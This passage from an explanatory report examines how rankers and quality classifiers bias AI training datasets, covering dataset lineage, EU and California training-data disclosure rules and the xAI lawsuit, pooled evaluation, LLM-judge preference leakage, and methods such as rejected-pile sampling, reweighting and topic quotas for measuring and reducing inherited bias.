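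Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the scored text with the date of scoring, and rescoring old text before comparing it with new text. Rescoring corrects the scores, but the 2020 version of Perspective determined which sentences entered RealToxicityPrompts, and rescoring can't add sentences that a later version would have picked.

### Datasets built from other datasets

Builders often start from someone else's dataset, so the ranker may have been used several datasets earlier. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) map the links between datasets. They argue that earlier work, including the Data Provenance Initiative's large audit of licensing and attribution, mostly examined datasets one at a time.

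They began with 83 popular text datasets for post-training, the later stage in which a language model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. AI agents read each dataset's web page, papers and blog posts, listed the datasets it came from, and then did the same for those. This led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which had used a similar method earlier, noted that informal and inconsistent documentation makes datasets difficult to trace.

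The average depth was 2.92 steps for math datasets, 2.82 for science, 2.12 for code and 1.05 for general data. In their graph, the researchers trace OpenHermes 2.5, which supplied part of the reference set for DCLM's quality classifier, back three levels. A web page's DCLM score therefore depends partly on choices made by people who probably didn't know about DCLM.

Dataset builders lose track of what they inherit from earlier datasets. Caco-1.3M, a math dataset, contains 37.95% of the questions in the benchmark Omni-MATH, although its builders never added that benchmark. The questions came from two earlier datasets, which contained 79.48% and 57.97% of them. Another dataset, open-instruct-v1, had a duplication rate of 46.48% because it included the same source more than once.

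A ranker's influence can spread in the same way. Suppose one builder keeps only the answers that GPT-4 scored 8 or higher, a second rewrites them, and a third mixes the rewritten answers with other data. The third builder may accurately name the second dataset as a source without knowing that GPT-4 scored the original answers or that low-scoring ones were removed. Li and colleagues' map might not show this either. For each link, it records the source, type of reuse, confidence level and supporting text, but it has no separate entry for a score or cut-off. It also can't recover sources that a builder forgot or concealed, so some chains are probably longer than they appear.

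### What the EU and California require

Two laws now require AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary that follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that the public can use. The newsletter Popular AI describes the law's 12 required topics in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

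| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers | Name, purpose, behavior and dates of the provider's own crawlers; the top 10% of web domains by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets; collection dates |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which products it came from | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it | Whether the developer used it |
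| Filtering | Removal of illegal content; the "general approach" to selecting part of a large public dataset | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
| Ranking objective | Not required | Not required |

The EU template reveals the most about the ranker when the ranker is an earlier model. Its section on synthetic data covers distillation and "AI feedback through reinforcement learning", so a company that used GPT-4 to grade answers would have to name GPT-4, but wouldn't have to publish the grading instructions or the scores. The section "does not include the use of AI models to clean or enrich data", so it probably wouldn't cover a CLIP filter or a quality classifier.

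The crawler section requires a "general description of crawler behaviour". Its examples include whether the crawler respects robots.txt and paywalls, but not the order in which it visits pages. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so it falls outside this section. For user data, the provider gives a "general description" of the products that supplied it. A company that trained on its social network's most-liked posts would have to mention the network, but not that it selected posts by likes.

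Suppose a company keeps the tenth of Common Crawl that looks most like popular Reddit explanations. In the EU, it would list Common Crawl and describe its "general approach to selecting those parts", for which "we kept high-quality pages" might be enough. The template's section on filtering wouldn't require more detail, since it covers illegal content and excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". In California, the company would have to give a reason for processing the data, but it could write "to improve quality", which is only the target label. Under both laws, it could keep the ranking objective, similarity to Reddit posts, secret.

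The Commission left out such details on purpose, to protect confidential information about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", according to its notice. The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise legal rights, for example over copyrighted work or personal data, and a list of web domains is more useful for that than a cut-off. But the notice also says that summaries should help other companies assess the diversity of the data, which is hard without knowing how the provider selected it.

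### Where the laws stand

The EU's requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Omnibus amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

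Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, before enforcement began, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four public summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each of the five documents for transparency on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest at 92.9%, while Phi-4 scored 33.3%. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about training data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

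These scores measure how well a provider completed the template. Apertus scored 100% for transparency in the sections on crawled data, synthetic data and data processing. A provider can get that score without disclosing a ranking objective, because the template doesn't require it.

AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. It sets no penalties, so California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law. Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries early, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems by broad source, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, so a reader couldn't use it to identify any ranker.

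### The trade-secret objection

xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued California on December 29, 2025, to block AB 2013. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argues that developers spend heavily on finding good data, especially from sources their competitors don't use. It says the law "hands competitors a roadmap" and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also says consumers care far more about how a model performs than about technical details of its training data. Its other objections are that the law compels speech and is too vague.

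According to Popular AI, California replies that a general summary satisfies the law and that xAI has not named any particular secret the law would expose. The state also says the summaries let people compare systems and look for the causes of bias. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that AI companies control information the public needs and that the law doesn't seem to unduly burden xAI's speech.

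Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. In the ruling, quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too "generalized" and "abstract". xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law while the case continues.

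The objection would be stronger against a law that required the full list at the start of this section. A developer's choice of quality classifier can change scores on standard tests by several points, as DCLM's comparison of reference sets showed, and a competitor could copy that choice from a detailed record. But much of the list could be useful without revealing the developer's filtering method. For example, a company could publish a random sample of rejected pages without publishing the classifier that rejected them, though a rival might learn something from a large sample.

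The AI Office can now demand technical documents from providers and seek access to their models. It could therefore also ask, in confidence, which classifier selected a model's training text and what kind of text that classifier rated as good, even though the public summary doesn't have to include either.

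## How can a dataset builder measure and reduce the inherited bias?

A dataset builder can know which classifier selected the data without knowing how much bias came with it. Builders usually find a model's faults by testing it, but the test items have often passed through the same ranker as the training items. If Google ranked one kind of bear picture too low, for example, that kind would be missing from both the pictures used to train the bear classifier and the pictures used to check it.

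### Tests that share the ranker

Search researchers have long had this problem, because nobody can judge every document in a large collection. Their usual solution is pooling. Several search systems each return, say, their top 100 documents for a query, and people judge every document in the combined pool. Anything outside the pool counts as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the pooled systems missed.

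How much bias a test collection inherits depends on its pool. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) found that an old collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, could still be used to evaluate new neural systems fairly. It also cites earlier work showing that pools are more reliable when they draw on varied systems and judges go further down each system's list. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) cites evidence that pools too small for their collection favor systems that retrieve documents containing the words of the topic's title.

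Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured the penalty for 11 search systems on four collections. For each of six families of systems, they counted the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant, then scored all the systems again. On a collection about COVID-19, 10 pairs of systems changed places, and the largest penalty was 0.055 on nDCG@10. On a collection of general questions, where the families found more of the same documents, no pair changed places.

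Judging every new document that a system retrieves removes these errors. The 11 systems' results overlapped, so this took about 650,000 judgments by GPT-4.1 instead of the 1.9 million needed to judge each system's results separately. But a good document that none of the systems retrieved still goes unjudged.

### MS MARCO

MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset that many developers use to train and test search systems, has much sparser labels. Its queries came from Bing's logs. For each query, Bing retrieved the top documents, software extracted ten passages from them, and an assessor marked a passage that contained an answer. In the development set, 94% of the 6,980 queries have only one marked passage, out of 8.8 million in the collection. A system scores 1 on a query if it ranks that passage first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on.

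In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021), Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues tested whether the marked passages were the best answers. They ran a neural ranker on all 6,980 queries, and its top-ranked passage differed from the marked passage on 5,112. Crowd workers compared the two passages without knowing which was which, and preferred the ranker's top passage 58.6% of the time.

The researchers then pooled the top passages from about a dozen leading systems for 500 queries and had workers pick the best one. Under these new labels, an imaginary system that always put the official passage first would score 0.33, while the best real system scored 0.58. The order of the leading systems also changed. The new labels somewhat favor the real systems, because most of the candidates were their top choices. But workers also preferred three systems' top passages to the official ones in direct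 comparisons, by a statistically significant margin.

Bing's ranking is one possible cause. Another is that the assessors didn't have to choose the best of the ten passages, so some better answers may have been among those ten. The study doesn't separate the two. The 500-query experiment cost $1,022, and the researchers estimated that judging the pools for every query would cost over $34,000.

The missing labels also affect training, because developers use unlabeled passages that resemble the query as negative examples. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for relevant passages among these negatives and GPT-4o check what it found. They report that up to 56% of MS MARCO's training examples contained at least one relevant passage mislabeled as negative, but the counts in their table (326,301 of 485,823) give 67%. When they relabeled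 these passages as positives in MS MARCO and several other datasets and retrained two search models, average nDCG@10 on 16 test sets rose from 0.508 to 0.515 for one model and from 0.504 to 0.518 for the other. Discarding every example that contained a mislabeled passage instead lowered the first model's score slightly, to 0.506.

### Judges that favor their own students

Language models are cheap judges, but a judge may be related to the model it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate student models on each teacher's answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

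The score measures how much higher each judge rates its own student than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, but Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess and the matching figure for Gemini. The table shows the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 with different judges.

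| Relation between the judge and the teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the score was close to zero. This only means that the two judges agreed, and they could still share a preference that people don't have.

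The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, so telling a judge to be fair is unlikely to help much. In a test against human judgments, prompting GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't reduce it. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Rewriting the answers in a different style reduced the preference leakage score between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the preference was therefore probably for style.

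The choice of judge matters less when the question is more objective. Li and colleagues found the least bias on mathematical questions. When Nelson and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the COVID-19 collection, the two judges disagreed about 27% of the documents but ranked the 11 search systems in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.89.

### Sampling the rejected pile

A builder who keeps the rejected items can test the ranker directly by having people judge a random sample of them. In the earlier example with two groups of 500 pages, the ranker rejected 320 pages from group A, of which 12.5% were good, and 410 from group B, of which 29% were good. A sample of 100 rejected pages from each group should contain about 12 good pages from A and 29 from B. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 6 percentage points, so samples of this size would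 usually reveal the bias.

Lawyers use a similar check when software helps them find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They sample the unreviewed documents to estimate "elusion", which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires a random sample of 385 documents, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400. With 100 documents, the margin can be as large as 10 points. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that a team that keeps sampling until the result looks good enough is likely to stop on a sample that, by chance, makes the result look better than it is.

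The check is cheap for text, because a dataset builder only has to pay someone to read 200 pages. A bank that wants to know whether it rejects good borrowers would have to lend money to a random sample of the people it normally turns down, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out.

A small sample of rejected pages will often miss the good ones if they are rare. If one in 1,000 is good, a sample of 100 will contain none about 90% of the time, even though a billion rejected pages would include a million good ones.

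### Reweighting what was kept

The builder can also use the samples to correct the bias. The builder estimates how many good pages the ranker missed in each group, then weights each kept page by one divided by the share of that group's good pages that the ranker kept. Propensity weighting for clicks uses the same idea.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages kept | 160 | 80 |
| Good pages missed, estimated from the sample | 12.5% of 320 = 40 | 29% of 410 ≈ 120 |
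| Share of good pages kept | 160/200 = 0.8 | 80/200 = 0.4 |
| Weight for each kept page | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |
| Good pages after weighting | 200 | 200 |
| Bad pages after weighting | 25 | 25 |

With these weights, a language model trains on the two groups equally often, but the weighting adds noise. Because some pages count more than others, the 270 kept pages carry about as much information as 240 equally weighted ones. The weights are also uncertain, since with a sample of 100, the estimated weight for group B could easily be anywhere from 2 to 3.

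As with clicks, weighting can't help if the ranker kept nothing from a group, because there are no pages to weight. If only two of B's 200 good pages had passed, each would count as 100, and the model would mostly learn the quirks of those two pages.

The same problem can occur inside a group. Suppose the 80 good pages kept from B are all written like encyclopedia articles, and the 120 missed ones are all chatty. Weighting would restore B's share of the dataset but add no chatty pages. To get those, the builder would have to search the rejected pages or collect new ones some other way.

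### Combining several rankers

Adding a second ranker may recover good pages that the first one missed. Suppose the second ranker has the same pass rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and the builder keeps every page that either one accepts. The share of good pages kept rises from 80% to 96% in group A and from 40% to 64% in group B. A's good pages are then 1.5 times as likely to be kept as B's, down from twice as likely. But more bad pages are kept too, and the share of kept pages that are good falls from 89% to about 85%. Adding a second ranker has no effect if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first.

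Real classifiers can differ a lot in which pages they select. *Nemotron-CC* applied FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers to one Common Crawl snapshot, and only 10.1% of the pages selected by at least one classifier were selected by both. *Nemotron-CC* then combined DCLM's classifier with two of its own. Each classifier sorted the pages into 20 levels, and each page received the highest of its three levels.

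| Classifier | Share of text rated high quality | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 |
| Nvidia's first | 9% | 58.1 |
| Nvidia's second | 14% | 58.0 |
| DCLM and both of Nvidia's combined | 25% | 59.4 |

The combination selected more than twice as much text as DCLM's classifier alone, with no loss of accuracy. The main drawback is having to run three classifiers on every page. The developers tried only one way of combining them, and only on English text. They also trained both of their own classifiers to predict language models' ratings of educational value, so a useful page that doesn't look educational could still score low on both. The experiment measured test accuracy but didn't examine whose writing was selected.

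### Balancing by topic

A builder can also set a quota for each kind of page and apply the ranker separately within each kind. In the two-group example, this would mean a lower cut-off for group B. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, QuaDMix, which combines several quality scores with topic labels.

*Organize the Web* (2025) tested quotas based on 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. The researchers chose the quotas to improve results on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. With no quality classifier, the quotas raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6. Adding them to FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised the average from 54.2 to 56.2, and adding them to DCLM's raised it from 55.1 to 56.1.

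Much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit came from its choice of topics and formats. Copying its mix of topics and formats but picking pages at random within each category produced 84% of its improvement over unfiltered text. For DCLM's classifier, the figure was 35%.

Finding good quotas took 512 small training runs for each set of categories. Quotas also correct only the balance between categories that the builder defined. If the ranker disfavored one dialect among health pages, a quota for health pages would not correct that bias. These quotas were chosen to raise test scores, so someone who wanted fair coverage of regions or groups would need different ones.

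### Keeping the page and its score

A builder can keep low-scoring pages instead of deleting them, and put the score at the start of each page. The model can then learn from the page while also learning what kind of page it is.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tried this with FineWeb-Edu's scores. A model trained with precise scores needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Scores rounded to whole numbers didn't help. But all the pages had already passed FineWeb-Edu's cut-off, so this doesn't show that scores can replace filtering.

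*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly on mathematical text. A language model sorted the pages into five levels, from "low" to "high", and the researchers added the level to the start of each page. They then trained models on only the top level, the top two or the top three. Including the lower levels gave better results for the same amount of computing. The model trained on only the top level eventually got worse, probably because it had seen the same few pages too many times.

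Scoring the data takes computing, but the researchers included it when they reported that tagging could match ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less computing. Users also have to choose which level to request, and "high" isn't always best. On HumanEval, a programming test, a model trained on tagged code scored 44.8% when asked for "medium-low" code and 36.0% when asked for "high". Requesting "high" may also bring back the grader's preferences, since the model learned what "high" means from the grader.

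A builder could also skip the filter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering. But large enough models, given enough training, predicted the text in three test sets best when trained on the unfiltered sample. One of those test sets was FineWeb-Edu, so this held even though a quality classifier had selected the test text.

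Models trained on unfiltered text need more computing power to match those trained on filtered text. For a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake one common set of filters at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. That prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. For now, most builders still get better models by filtering. Skipping it also wouldn't add pages that the crawler never visited.

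### Choosing a different teacher

When the upstream ranker is an earlier model, the builder can choose one from a different family than the model being trained. Hidden traits pass less easily between families, as the experiments with number sequences showed, though opinions in ordinary text can still be passed on. Choosing a judge unrelated to the teacher also helps, since the preference leakage score fell from 23.6% to 2.8% when the judges came from an older series.

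Avoiding a model family may reduce accuracy if the best available teacher belongs to it. Li and colleagues didn't measure this, but they found that the score depended on the type of training. It was 23.6% when students were trained on the models' own answers, and 5.2% when the models only picked the better of two answers and the students learned from those choices.

### When to leave the bias alone

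Sometimes the ranker's objective is what the builder wants. In *Organize the Web*, FineWeb-Edu's classifier raised ARC-Challenge scores from 34.0 to 42.3 but lowered HellaSwag scores from 57.5 to 56.0. Removing the classifier's preference for educational pages would probably make a science tutor worse, but the same preference could be a problem for a model that gives advice about cooking or home repairs.

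A builder can check whether the objective fits the task in four steps:

1. Write down the target label and the groups that matter, before looking at the ranker's scores.
2. Draw a random sample from each group as it was before ranking, and have people judge it without seeing the scores.
3. Calculate what share of the good items in each group the ranker kept.
4. Train one small model on the ranker's selection and another on the same number of reweighted items, and test both on the judged sample, leaving its items out of the training data.

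The builder can leave the ranking alone if the ranker kept similar shares of the good items from every group and the model trained on its selection does at least as well as the other model in each group. In the two-group example, a sample of 200 pages per group would contain about 80 good ones, so each share would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The ranker in that example kept 80% of the good pages from group A and 40% from group B, so it would clearly fail unless the model was only for people in group A.

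It can also be better to leave a small bias alone. Suppose the ranker kept 80% of A's good pages and 75% of B's. The correct weights would be 1.25 and 1.33, but sampling 100 rejected pages from A would only narrow its weight to between about 1.1 and 1.4, so correcting the difference would mostly add noise.
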